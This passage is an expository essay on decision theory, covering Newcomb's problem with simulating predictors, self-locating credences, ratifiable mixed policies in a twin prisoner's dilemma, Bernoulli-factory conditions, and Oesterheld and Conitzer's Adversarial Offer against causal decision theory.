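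This reply is less convincing when the predictor simulates the agent. If the simulation reproduces everything, including the fly, the agent's present experiences are certain to occur whether the coin lands heads or tails, so they are no evidence about the coin. Neal regards such exact repetition as arguably impossible, but an agent who accepts it as part of the problem needs another reason to be a thirder.

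### Good predictions and near-perfect ones

In the 2026 paper, Neal argues that we can't say what to do in Newcomb's problem until we know how the predictor works. With the usual prizes, EDT recommends one box when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent. A predictor could reach that accuracy by sorting people into categories and finding out what most people in each category choose. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their religion, their diet and the books they have read. The predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, perhaps by consulting church membership lists, library records or bowling scores.

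This procedure involves nothing like a copy of the participant, so participants can be sure they are real. The prediction depends on facts that the present choice can't alter, and taking both boxes gains $1,000. Neal thinks people find this hard to accept because the causal links between their choice and the prediction are too numerous to picture. He thinks that if they could see all the links, they would take both boxes, whatever the links were.

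A scheme of this kind produces a real Newcomb problem only if the predictor's accuracy still holds given everything the participant knows, including her own thoughts so far. Neal discusses a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger that fails this condition. The predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides.

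The philosopher John Pollock described a simpler case, in which the predictor relies on a single gene. For $500 the participant can take a test that reveals which variant she has. She would take both boxes after either result, so Pollock concluded that she should save the $500 and take both boxes now. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, denies that this follows. Her choice stops being evidence about the box once she sees the result, so the right choice may change. Neal sides with Pollock. This is the usual disagreement between CDT and EDT, and uncertainty about being a simulation can't resolve it, since there is no simulation. The best policy is therefore still not ratifiable.

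Neal argues that a predictor could reach 99.99 per cent accuracy only by simulating the person's thoughts in detail, along with the room, because someone's choice may depend on whether a memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. On a functionalist view of the mind, the right pattern of processing is enough for consciousness, so the simulation is conscious too and can't tell that it is not the original. CDT then recommends taking one box, by the same margin of $499,500. Neal concludes that the appeal of one-boxing against a near-perfect predictor is no evidence for EDT, since CDT also recommends it.

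Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a human being this well. Quantum states can't be copied without disturbing them, and some people's decisions may depend on details too fine to measure.

Neal leaves aside the case of a participant who doesn't know which of the two kinds of predictor she faces. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *s* that the predictor simulates her. On average there are then *s* simulations for each real agent. With the usual prizes, one-boxing is causally better if 1,000,000*s* exceeds 1,000, which means *s* only has to be greater than one in a thousand. Neal's advice to take both boxes therefore applies only to people who are almost certain that nobody is simulating them.

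### When several simulations make it best to randomise

A predictor who can't measure a brain exactly might build some random variation into the simulation, run it several times and go with the majority. Neal works out the case of three simulations. Each simulated agent, like the real one, chooses by its own random draw and one-boxes with probability *p*. The predictor fills the box if at least two of the three simulations one-box, so the policy is worth

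1,000,000 · [3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³] + 1,000(1 − *p*).

One-boxing for certain is worth $1,000,000. But a single simulation that two-boxes can't change the majority, while a real agent who two-boxes collects an extra $1,000, so a very small chance of two-boxing raises the expected payoff. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, the slope of the expected payoff is 6,000,000*p*(1 − *p*) − 1,000. The best policy is to one-box with probability about 0.99983, which is worth $1,000,000.08.

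The same policy is ratifiable. There are three simulations and one real agent, so the agent's credence in being real is ¼. If it is a simulation, its choice matters only when the other two disagree, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The causal advantage of one-boxing is

¾ · 2*p*(1 − *p*) · 1,000,000 − ¼ · 1,000.

This is a quarter of the slope, as the theorem about exact copies requires for four positions, so both are zero at the same *p*. An agent who expected to one-box slightly more often than this would prefer to two-box, and one who expected to do so slightly less often would prefer to one-box.

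Eight cents is a trivial gain, but Neal uses it to argue against the idea that the real and simulated participants are a single person who must always choose alike. If they were, randomising could not help. The calculation covers only deliberate randomising, and Neal doesn't address what an agent should do if its simulations differ because some get distracted and reason badly.

The majority rule also makes two-boxing for certain ratifiable, even though that policy earns only $1,000. An agent who expects every other copy to two-box has no reason to one-box, because its single vote would not fill the box. With one perfect simulation, two-boxing for certain is not ratifiable.

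### A bet on the prediction

Neal also considers a problem of Ahmed's called Newcomb insurance. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the clear box is empty. After choosing, the agent has to bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. If the predictor is almost always right, the best plan, judged from outside, is to take one box and bet that the prediction was right, which almost always yields $125.

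A causal reasoner who is certain of being real would reject that plan, because taking two boxes and betting "wrong" pays $50 more whatever the predictor foresaw. But an agent who expects to do that also expects the predictor to have foreseen it, and would then prefer to take one box and bet "wrong". That plan is also unstable, and no pure plan is ratifiable.

Now suppose the agent has credence ½ that it is the simulation and expects to follow the $125 plan. If it switches to two boxes and "wrong", the real agent makes $175 if the switch happens in reality, but loses $75 if it happens in the simulation, because that misleads the predictor. The average is $50. The other alternatives average at most $100, so the $125 plan, which is best from outside, is now ratifiable.

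### Which predictions could be oneself?

All of this assumes that the predictor makes some predictions by running a simulation that could be the agent. Aaronson made this true by definition. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he called the prediction task "you-complete", by analogy with the hardest problems in a complexity class, because reliable prediction would require another copy of you. Neal relied less on definition in an earlier paper. Nozick had ruled out backward causation, so Neal challenged anyone who took the paradox seriously to suggest another way to predict accurately without a simulation. The town of Norwegians and Italians is an example with 80 per cent accuracy. Nobody has an equally concrete example of a predictor that is right 99.99 per cent of the time about people who are still undecided when they reach the boxes.

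Neal disagrees with Cooper and colleagues about simulations that match the agent's behaviour but have no experiences. Neal considers consciousness essential. On this view, an agent who knows that it is conscious knows it is not an unconscious simulation, and should treat the forecast like one based on bowling scores. Cooper and colleagues suggest that only behaviour or function matters, which would make the predictor's inner workings irrelevant.

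Their suggestion is harder to defend if credences are ordinary beliefs about where one is. If the prediction comes from a printed table that happens to match the agent's choices perfectly, the agent seems able to rule out being the table, because the table has no thoughts. Giving some credence to being the table would still lead the agent to the ex ante optimal choice. But the credence would then be a way to give the right weight to an influence on the prediction, and the agent would need an argument that belief should depend on behaviour alone.

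Another objection, which goes back to Nozick, supposes that the agent has a friend who can see into both boxes. Whatever she sees, she would advise taking both, so why shouldn't the agent follow the advice it knows she would give? Neal answers that if the agent is the simulation, the friend may not be there at all, and that a friend who is there and understands the situation would recommend taking one box. But a friend who is with the real agent and knows it is real should still recommend taking both. The agent has reason to ignore her advice because it lacks her information.

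### Whose money counts?

The simulation presumably ends soon after it chooses, so it never spends the million. If it cares only about itself, its choice makes no difference to anything it wants. The causal calculation becomes ½ · 0 − ½ · 1,000, which is negative, so the agent two-boxes. Neal accepts this but finds such indifference to the real participant bizarre, since the simulation has almost the same thoughts as she does and is never sure that it isn't her. Neal also doubts that the attitude is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, and someone who cared only about "me" in this narrow sense would have no reason to care about their own future either.

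One objection is that Neal is now criticising the agent's desires, which decision theory usually takes as given. A person can care about her own future because it continues her life and still not care about a duplicate, so the simulation argument works only for agents with suitable desires. But the requirement is mild. One-boxing is better if the simulation values the real agent's money even slightly more than a thousandth as much as the real agent does. Neal noted in 2006 that it is also enough for the agent to have planned all along to give the winnings to charity.

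In the online puzzle *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, the copies are selfish. A woman at a computer can press "sim" for $10 or "not sim" for $9. If she presses "sim", the computer creates 1,000 simulated copies of her, each of whom faces what looks like the same choice. A copy gets $2 for "sim" and $1 for "not sim", and neither choice creates further copies. The woman and her copies each want only the money they will hold themselves, and they will all choose alike.

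Whoever she is, "sim" pays her a dollar more. A causal reasoner therefore presses it whatever her credences. But if she presses "not sim", there are no copies, so she must be the original and will leave with $9. If she presses "sim", she has one chance in 1,001 of being the original, and she should expect only

(10 + 1,000 · 2) ÷ 1,001 ≈ $2.01.

One commenter compared the case for "not sim" to destroying the evidence for global warming. Destroying the evidence would lower everyone's expectation of a catastrophe without making one less likely, and "not sim" likewise keeps the woman's expectations high without making the original richer. Another commenter denied that physically identical agents could have different goals, and wanted to assign utilities to complete histories of the world. Others replied that a selfish utility function can take both a history and an identity as inputs.

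This dispute matters for ratifiability because calculating a policy's ex ante expected utility requires a single utility for each history. "Sim" is best if only the original's money counts ($10 against $9) or if everyone's money is added up ($2,010 against $9), but "not sim" is best if the average per person counts. Until we choose among these, the puzzle has no ex ante optimal policy, and we can't ask whether the best policy is ratifiable. Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty only because we stipulate that only the real agent's winnings matter.

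### A twin in different shoes

An agent can sometimes tell herself apart from her dependants. Suppose that two psychological twins sit in separate rooms, and each can either send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000. One wears blue shoes and the other red. Both know this, and each can see her own shoes, so each knows which twin she is. They are so alike that they will almost certainly make the same choice, so if the twin in blue sends the money, she can expect to receive $1,000,000. But she has no uncertainty about her identity that could give her a reason to send it, and CDT recommends keeping the $1,000.

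This is a serious objection to using such uncertainty to rescue CDT, because the case for cooperating seems no weaker than it was without the shoes. The objection applies less to a predictor's simulation. If a sign on the wall identified the simulated agent as the simulation, it could one-box and the real agent could then take both boxes, so the simulated choice would no longer be a reliable prediction. An accurate simulation therefore has to see what the real agent will see.

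Cooper and colleagues drop the usual restriction on self-locating beliefs, so an agent can give credence to positions where she would see something different. One reason they give is the case of the twins with differently coloured shoes. If the twin in blue has a credence of ½ in each position and cares throughout about the money of the twin in blue, sending the million has the same $499,500 advantage as one-boxing. They also prefer not to assume which observations a dependant's simulations contain. The twin in red might, for instance, decide by first imagining what she would do in blue shoes. The agent could then wonder whether she is part of that imagining, and she couldn't find out by looking at her shoes.

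That reply depends on one twin modelling the other. If they are alike only because they share genes and an upbringing, a credence of ½ in wearing red shoes contradicts what the agent can see, and Neal would not ask her to have it. Neal thinks similarity between two people resembles prediction by category, since one twin's choice is just as good a guide to what anyone else of the same type will choose. If neither twin cares about the other, Neal advises keeping the $1,000.

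## A twin who follows the majority of three samples

The twins in different shoes almost certainly choose alike. In the main example of Cooper and colleagues, the resemblance is looser. Police have caught Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora robbing a bank. Each can cooperate with the other by refusing to testify, or defect by testifying against her. Dorothea decides once. Theodora takes a sleeping drug that stops her forming new memories, then wakes twice to face the same decision. Her testimony on either occasion is enough to incriminate Dorothea, so she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Both twins know all this, and each cares only about her own sentence. Dorothea's utilities are:

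| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea gains 2 by defecting, whatever Theodora does, and she gains 3 from Theodora's double cooperation regardless of her own choice. If Dorothea reasons causally and is certain that she is Dorothea, she defects.

But the twins think alike, so Dorothea's policy is evidence about Theodora's. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, she believes that Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability

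F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³,

independently on the two occasions. At *p* = ½ this is also ½, but it only falls to 1/6 when Dorothea is certain to defect and only rises to 5/6 when she is certain to cooperate. Theodora is the more indecisive twin. (In a second version of the problem, the dependence function contains a square root and needs a different treatment.)

### The best policy from outside

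Since the two gains simply add up, Dorothea's ex ante expected utility is

EU(*p*) = 2(1 − *p*) + 3F(*p*)².

Both pure policies are worth 25/12, or about 2.08. By always cooperating instead of always defecting, Dorothea gives up 2 and raises the chance of double cooperation from 1/36 to 25/36, which is also worth 2.

A mixed policy does better. The slope of F is 4*p*(1 − *p*), so the slope of the expected utility is

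EU′(*p*) = 24*p*(1 − *p*)F(*p*) − 2.

This is negative at both ends and positive in the middle, so as *p* rises from 0 to 1, expected utility falls from 2.08 to about 1.68 near *p* = 0.36, climbs to about 2.19 near *p* = 0.88, and falls back to 2.08. The ex ante optimal policy is therefore to cooperate with probability 0.88. When Dorothea is nearly certain to cooperate, a small change in *p* hardly affects Theodora's behaviour, so a slight chance of defecting loses Dorothea little and still earns her 2 whenever she defects.

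### Rebuilding the twin from samples

Theodora is not an exact copy of Dorothea, so the theorem about exact copies doesn't apply directly. Cooper and colleagues get around this by building Theodora out of exact copies. Suppose that each time she wakes, she runs three simulations of Dorothea and sees one action from each, drawn at random according to Dorothea's policy. She doesn't see *p* itself. We can call these sampled simulations. As in Neal's example with three simulations, the probability that a majority cooperates is

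M(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

Now suppose that Theodora does what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. She then cooperates with probability

(5/6)M(*p*) + (1/6)(1 − M(*p*)) = 1/6 + (2/3)M(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³,

which is F(*p*). The model reproduces the dependence exactly, at every *p*.

Under the proposal, Dorothea should form her self-locating beliefs as if Theodora thought this way, although nothing in the story implies that Theodora does.

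### Six simulations and one Dorothea

Whatever anyone does, each run of the modified problem uses Dorothea's policy seven times: in three simulations at Theodora's first waking, in three at her second, and in Dorothea's own decision. Under GT, Dorothea therefore has credence 6/7 that she is a simulation and 1/7 that she is the real Dorothea.

If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her action affects the majority only when the other two simulations at that waking disagree, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). When it does affect the majority, it raises Theodora's chance of cooperating from 1/6 to 5/6, a difference of 2/3. And Theodora's cooperation at one waking helps only if she also cooperates at the other, which has probability F(*p*). The expected gain is thus

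3 · 2*p*(1 − *p*) · (2/3) · F(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*)F(*p*).

Weighting the two cases by her credences, Dorothea finds that the causal advantage of cooperating is

(6/7) · 4*p*(1 − *p*)F(*p*) − (1/7) · 2 = [24*p*(1 − *p*)F(*p*) − 2] / 7.

This is one seventh of the slope of EU, as the theorem about exact copies requires when there are seven positions.

We can now find every ratifiable policy. Suppose first that Dorothea expects always to defect. The other two simulations then never disagree, so her vote can't matter. Cooperating has a causal advantage of −2/7, so always defecting is ratifiable. If she expects always to cooperate, her vote can't matter either, and the advantage of cooperating is again −2/7. She would therefore rather defect, so always cooperating is not ratifiable.

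A mixed policy is ratifiable only if Dorothea is indifferent. Six simulated votes have to balance one real loss of 2, so each vote must be worth 1/3. The value of a vote, 4*p*(1 − *p*)F(*p*), rises from zero to about 0.59 when *p* is near two thirds, then falls back to zero, so it equals 1/3 twice, at *p* of about 0.36 and about 0.88. At the first point, the other two votes disagree 46 per cent of the time, but Theodora has only a 36 per cent chance of cooperating at her other waking. At the second, the other votes disagree only 21 per cent of the time, but her chance of cooperating is 81 per cent.

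| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Chance that Theodora cooperates twice | Ex ante expected utility | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 2.08 | yes |
| about 0.36 | 0.13 | 1.68 | yes |
| about 0.88 | 0.65 | 2.19 | yes |
| 1 | 0.69 | 2.08 | no |

The best policy is ratifiable, but so is the worst one, which is to cooperate with probability 0.36. EU has its global minimum there, so Dorothea would do better with any other policy, including always cooperating, which is not ratifiable.

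### Why the worst policy passes

Shifting a mixed policy towards cooperating changes EU at the rate (1 − *p*)EU′(*p*), and shifting it towards defecting changes EU at the rate −*p*EU′(*p*). These rates have opposite signs unless both are zero. The derivative condition allows neither rate to be positive, so a mixed policy of Dorothea's meets it exactly when EU′(*p*) = 0, which can happen at a local minimum of EU as well as at a local maximum.

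Moving away from 0.36 helps, but the gain is second-order. If Dorothea shifts her probability of cooperating by ten percentage points in either direction, her expected utility rises by about 0.04. If she shifts it by one point, it rises by only about 0.0004. The gain comes from changing several actions together, since one extra cooperation makes the others more valuable. A causal reasoner considers changing one action while the other six positions follow the old policy, and the gains and losses from that change cancel.

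Tewolde and colleagues give a starker example. A player chooses among L, C and R without being able to tell her first turn from her second, and later chooses between X and Y. She earns 5 if she plays L, then R, then X. If her policy is always to play C and X, she earns nothing, and changing any single action would still earn her nothing, so the policy is ratifiable. But if she gives L and R a small probability of ε/2 each, she earns an expected 5(ε/2)², because she sometimes makes both of the changes she needs.

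Dorothea's indifference at 0.36 is also unstable. If she expects to cooperate slightly more often, each vote is worth more than 1/3 and she strictly prefers to cooperate; if slightly less often, she strictly prefers to defect. At 0.88 these preferences are reversed, so a small error in her expectations would push her back towards the policy. Requiring stability as well as ratifiability would therefore exclude the worst policy, but it would still allow the policy of always defecting, which is stable and worth 0.11 less than the best policy.

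An evidential reasoner with double-halving beliefs avoids this problem. All seven positions look the same to her, so she compares whole policies by their ex ante expected utility and accepts only 0.88. The causal reasoner finds three policies ratifiable, including the best one, but she can't tell from ratifiability alone which is best. That choice is hard in general, since Tewolde and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a problem has a ratifiable policy worth at least a given amount. Which ratifiable policy she finds also matters in practice. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* compared methods of searching for ratifiable policies on 61 test problems. Regret-matching methods always found policies at least as valuable as those found by ordinary gradient methods, and often better ones.

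### The general result

The construction works for any dependant that an agent can rebuild from a fixed number of samples. Suppose that some rule *g* takes *N* actions, drawn independently from the agent's policy π, and returns a probability distribution over the dependant's actions, so that

F(π) = E[*g*(A₁, …, A_*N*)].

Cooper and colleagues replace each of the dependant's positions with a chain of *N* positions, with an exact copy of the agent at each. The copies act in turn, and the model records their actions. After the last copy has acted, *g* turns the record into the dependant's action, and the problem continues as in the original. For Theodora, *N* is 3, and *g* returns cooperation with probability 5/6 or 1/6, depending on what the majority of the copies did. Every policy has the same ex ante expected utility as before, and every dependence function is now the identity.

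The theorem about exact copies then implies that, if finitely many sampled actions are enough to build every dependence function, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that meet the derivative condition. These policies always include the ex ante optimal ones.

An agent can also express these beliefs without the chains. She keeps the original positions, multiplies the weight of each by the number of samples its dependant takes, and adds a transformation function, which specifies what the dependant does if the agent takes a given action in the dependant's position. If Dorothea is in Theodora's position and cooperates, Theodora cooperates with probability 5/6 − (2/3)(1 − *p*)². If Dorothea defects there, Theodora cooperates with probability 1/6 + (2/3)*p*². When *p* is 0.88, these probabilities are about 0.82 and 0.68. Their difference is (4/3)*p*(1 − *p*), the same influence as before.

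The sampling model is never unique, since Theodora could always run a fourth simulation and ignore it. A different model shows how much the credences can vary. Suppose that at each waking Theodora tosses a fair coin to decide with probability 1/3, and otherwise runs three simulations and follows the majority without error. She still cooperates with probability 1/6 + (2/3)M(*p*). But now she runs only four simulations on average over the two wakings, so Dorothea's credence in being a simulation is 4/5 instead of 6/7. Her vote is worth more when she is a simulation, because Theodora never reverses the majority, and the causal advantage of cooperating is

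(4/5) · 6*p*(1 − *p*)F(*p*) − (1/5) · 2 = [24*p*(1 − *p*)F(*p*) − 2] / 5.

The numerator has not changed, so the same three policies are ratifiable.

This independence from the model is reassuring if we only want advice about what to do, but less so if the credences are supposed to be ordinary beliefs. Dorothea knows how Theodora's behaviour varies with hers, but not how Theodora arrives at it, and this doesn't determine whether she should be 4/5 or 6/7 confident that she is a simulation.

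### Which dependence functions qualify

A dependence function can come from sampled actions only if it can be written as a polynomial in *p* and *q* = 1 − *p* with non-negative coefficients. A given sequence of *N* samples with *k* cooperations has probability *p*^*k* · *q*^(*N*−*k*). The dependant's chance of cooperating is the sum, over all sequences, of this probability times the chance of cooperation that *g* assigns to the sequence. The coefficients are non-negative because the chances that *g* assigns are. The same argument applies to the dependant's chance of defecting.

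Cooper and colleagues prove that the converse holds too. If every action's probability can take this form, the agent can read the rule *g* off the coefficients. Theodora's function seems to fail because of the −(4/3)*p*³, but since *p* + *q* = 1, we can rewrite it as

F = (1/6)*q*³ + 3 · (1/6)*pq*² + 3 · (5/6)*p*²*q* + (5/6)*p*³.

One sequence has no cooperations, three have one, three have two, and one has three. Dividing each coefficient by the corresponding number of sequences gives Theodora's chances of cooperating after zero, one, two and three sampled cooperations. These are 1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 5/6, the same as in the noisy majority vote.

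The function 4*p*(1 − *p*) does not qualify. It describes a dependant who is certain to cooperate when the agent tosses a fair coin and certain to defect when the agent is certain of either action. If a rule based on *N* samples produced this function, it would have to return defection after *N* defections in a row, because those are the only samples she sees when *p* = 0. But *N* defections in a row also occur with probability (½)^*N* when *p* = ½, so she would sometimes defect where the function requires her always to cooperate. In terms of coefficients, the cooperation probability 4*pq* is acceptable, but the defection probability, 1 − 4*pq* = (*p* − *q*)², is not. It is zero at *p* = ½, and a sum of terms with non-negative coefficients can be zero there only if every coefficient is zero.

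Slightly weaker versions of this function do qualify. The probability that two samples disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the probability that three samples are not unanimous is 3*p*(1 − *p*). Expanding the defection probability in the same way for larger *N* shows that 3.9*p*(1 − *p*) takes at least 39 samples. This minimum grows without limit as the multiplier approaches 4.

Probability theorists study the same question as the problem of Bernoulli factories, which are procedures that turn flips of a coin with unknown bias into a flip with some desired bias. *Combinatorial Bernoulli Factories* (2020) contains a parallel result that a procedure using finitely many flips always yields a polynomial with non-negative coefficients, and that any such polynomial has a procedure if it is scaled down enough. Allowing an unlimited number of flips would still not make 4*p*(1 − *p*) possible. *Note on Finite-Automata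 Bernoulli Factories for Rational Functions* (2026) states the criterion for that case, which Keane and O'Brien proved for one coin and Morina extended. The function must be continuous, and both the function and its complement (1 minus the function) must stay above some positive multiple of a power of *p*(1 − *p*). The complement of 4*p*(1 − *p*) fails this test because it is zero at *p* = ½, where any such bound is positive.

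With two actions, a polynomial passes the test for a finite number of samples if it is constant, or if it stays strictly between 0 and 1 whenever the agent's policy is mixed. The square root in the other version of the twins' problem fails because it is not a polynomial.

With three or more actions, a polynomial qualifies if it never gives any of the dependant's actions probability zero. But if some probability does reach zero, checking where it does so is no longer enough. Cooper and colleagues consider a dependant who takes the first of three actions with probability

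*f* = [(*p*₁ − ½)² + ¼*p*₃²] · *p*₃,

and divides the remaining probability equally between the other two. This is zero only when *p*₃ is zero, so it raises no problem like that of 4*p*(1 − *p*). Now compare the policies (½, ½ − ε, ε) and (0, 1 − ε, ε) for a small ε. The first gives every action at least a third of the probability that the second gives it, so we can treat each sample from the first policy as having at least one chance in three of coming from the second. All *N* samples come from the second with probability at least (⅓)^*N*. If the function came from samples, *f* under the first policy would therefore be at least (⅓)^*N* times *f* under the second. In fact the ratio is ε²/(1 + ε²), which shrinks to zero with ε, so no fixed number of samples is enough.

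## An offer that punishes predictable buyers: the best policy under sampled simulation

A predictor that simulates an agent can also use the results against it. Cooper and colleagues give an example based on the Adversarial Offer, which Oesterheld and Conitzer devised as an argument against CDT in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). A seller offers a buyer two closed boxes for $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. Yesterday she predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time, and he knows all this.

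Whichever box he buys contains $3 only if the seller failed to predict that choice, which has probability 0.25. From an outside perspective, his expected return from buying is therefore 0.25 · $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so under EDT he should keep his dollar.

Under CDT, he should buy a box. He can't affect what is in the boxes, so he estimates how likely each one is to be full without treating his own choice as evidence. Box 1 is full if the seller predicted that he would buy box 2 or nothing, and box 2 is full if she predicted box 1 or nothing. These two probabilities add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more, and that box seems to offer an expected gain of at least ½ · 3 − 1 = $0.50. Once he has paid for it, he too thinks it is probably empty.

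### The case against CDT

A two-boxer who leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000 can say that the predictor never gave her the chance of a million. The buyer can't make that excuse, because he could have walked away without losing anything. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. They add that anyone able to predict a causal reasoner has an incentive to make him this offer, so it is harder to dismiss as a case that will never arise.

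They also show how the seller can make the expected loss certain. Suppose the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her 20 cents. He knows that he will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he regards that purchase as something he can predict but not choose. He expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays the 20. He has now lost money for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

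*Frustration and Delay* describes another case in which CDT treats present and future choices differently. One of two boxes holds $1 million, and a predictor has almost certainly put it in the one the agent won't end up taking. She can take a box now, or accept $1,000 and choose between the same boxes in five minutes. Accepting the $1,000 affects neither which box she ends up with nor what is in it, yet according to CDT she should turn it down. If she chooses now, at least one box seems to have an even chance of holding the million, but she expects any box she takes later to be empty.

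Jack Spencer and Ian Wells had described a similar predictor, the Frustrater, in 2019. In Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory*, the agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If the Frustrater predicted that she would take one box, it put $100 in the other, and if it predicted the envelope, it put $50 in each box. The boxes always hold $100 in total, so their causal values add up to $100. At least one is therefore worth $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope. But people who choose a box usually get nothing. Spencer shows that an agent who knows she will follow CDT would rather have $35 than face this choice, even though the envelope would guarantee her $40.

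Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, replies that people may prefer the envelope only because they dislike risk. Some causal theories give extra weight to bad outcomes. In Solomon's example of such a theory, an agent who is 50 per cent confident that the Frustrater foresaw the envelope, and 25 per cent confident for each box, values a box at only $31.25 and takes the envelope. But Solomon grants that an agent who was confident enough that the Frustrater foresaw the envelope would prefer a box.

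This limits how much the reply can help with the Adversarial Offer. A buyer who expects to abstain thinks the seller has probably filled both boxes, and gives at least one of them a 7/8 chance of holding $3. With the same attitude to risk as in Solomon's example, he values buying that box at 3 · (7/8)² − 1, or about $1.30, so abstaining is still not ratifiable.

### Buyers who randomise

The original argument assumes that the seller can predict any source of randomness the buyer has. If he could choose a box by tossing a coin she can't predict, he would find $3 half the time and gain 50 cents on average. Requiring ratifiability would lead him to do this, because buying each box with probability ½ is then the only ratifiable policy. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz similarly advises a causal reasoner to stay undecided between the boxes, which will make a profit if the seller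 can't foresee how the indecision ends. If she can, Schwarz thinks no choice is stable, but finds it intuitively better to buy nothing than to buy a box.

Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a buyer would have to be completely unpredictable to be safe. Suppose the seller is right only 55 per cent of the time. She can put $2.10 in the box instead of $3, and a causal reasoner will still expect to gain at least 5 cents from one of the boxes, while she makes 5.5 cents on average. Few people are unpredictable enough to avoid this. They mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and had reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller who has its source code can predict it perfectly.

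The seller can also punish randomising by leaving both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will toss a coin. In this variant, no option is ratifiable. A buyer who expects to randomise expects empty boxes and would rather keep his dollar. If he expects to abstain, he thinks the boxes are full and wants to buy one, and if he expects to buy a particular box, he would rather have the other. He could avoid this problem only by randomising in a way that the seller can't detect. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider assuming that he can do so little better than declaring such predictors impossible.

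### Four simulations

The version in Cooper and colleagues also punishes randomising, but its predictor can fail to detect it. The predictor simulates the agent four times and sees one action each time. If all four simulations take the same box, it puts $3 in the other one. If all four abstain, it puts $3 in one of the boxes at random, much like a variant of the Frustrater in *Frustration and Delay* that tosses a coin if it foresees the envelope. Otherwise, it leaves both boxes empty. The real agent then pays $1 for a box or abstains.

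Let *p* be the probability that the agent buys a box, and *t* the probability that it chooses box 1 if it buys. The policy's ex ante expected utility in dollars is

EU(*p*, *t*) = −*p* + (3/2)*p*(1 − *p*)⁴ + 3*p*⁵*t*(1 − *t*)[*t*³ + (1 − *t*)³].

The first term is the price. The second covers runs in which all four simulations abstain and the real agent buys, with an even chance of picking the full box. The third covers runs in which all four simulations take one box and the real agent takes the other. (The appendix's formal list of payoffs swaps the boxes and leaves out the $1 price when the agent wins, but this formula agrees with the rules as the text describes them.)

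The best *t* doesn't depend on *p*. If we write *s* for *t*(1 − *t*), the part of the third term that varies with *t* is *s*(1 − 3*s*), which is highest at *s* = 1/6. That gives

*t* = ½ ± 1/(2√3), or about 0.79 and 0.21,

and the third term becomes *p*⁵/4. The expected utility is then highest when *p* is about 0.046, where it is about 1.1 cents. So there are two ex ante optimal policies, which are mirror images. Each abstains more than 95 per cent of the time and, when it buys, favours one of the boxes by nearly four to one.

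Buying rarely is best because the agent profits when it looks like someone who never buys. At *p* = 0.046, all four simulations abstain 83 per cent of the time, so a real purchase returns $3 about 41 per cent of the time, for an average gain of 24 cents. If the agent bought less often, each purchase would gain more, up to nearly 50 cents, but there would be fewer of them. If it bought more often, its simulations would too, and the smaller gain per purchase would outweigh the benefit of extra purchases.

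The uneven split matters only if all four simulations buy the same box, which happens less than twice in a million runs. In that case, the agent gains if it buys the other box in reality. This four-to-one pattern is most likely when *t* is close to 4/5. Compared with an even split, *t* = 0.79 raises the expected payoff by *p*⁵/16, or about one cent per 750,000 plays. Although this gain is small, the uneven split is strictly better, so no policy with an even split is ex ante optimal.

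With a single simulation, the best policy is to always buy and to choose the box by flipping a fair coin, which earns 50 cents on average. Cooper and colleagues note that this is also the only ratifiable policy for one simulation. With two or three simulations, the formula for the third term changes, but an even split is still best. Four is the smallest number of simulations for which an uneven split does better.

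### Checking the best policy from inside

Because the predictor responds only to sampled actions, the theorem about such predictors implies that both optimal policies are ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues rely on the theorem and don't work through the agent's reasoning. The figures below are therefore a separate check, for the policy with *t* = 0.79, which favours box 1.

Every run contains four simulations and one real agent, so under GT the agent has credence 4/5 that it is a simulation and 1/5 that it is real. If it is a simulation and abstains, this makes a difference only if the other three abstain too, which has probability (1 − *p*)³, or about 0.87. The predictor then puts $3 in a random box, and the real agent has a probability of *p*/2 of buying that box. Abstaining in a simulation is therefore worth

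3 · (*p*/2) · (1 − *p*)³ ≈ $0.060.

The table gives the causal value of each action in cents. For a simulation, this value is relative to a prediction that leaves both boxes empty.

| Action | If real (1/5) | If simulated (4/5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | 6.02 | 4.82 |
| Buy box 1 | 24.09 | almost 0 | 4.82 |
| Buy box 2 | 24.09 | almost 0 | 4.82 |

Buying gains the real agent 24 cents, and abstaining gains 6 cents in each of four simulations, which also totals 24 cents. The agent is therefore indifferent between buying and abstaining.

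The agent must also be indifferent between the boxes. If it is real, it prefers box 2, because the predictor fills box 2 if all four simulations take box 1, which is about 194 times as likely as all four taking box 2. But both events are so rare that the preference is worth only about 5.3 millionths of a dollar.

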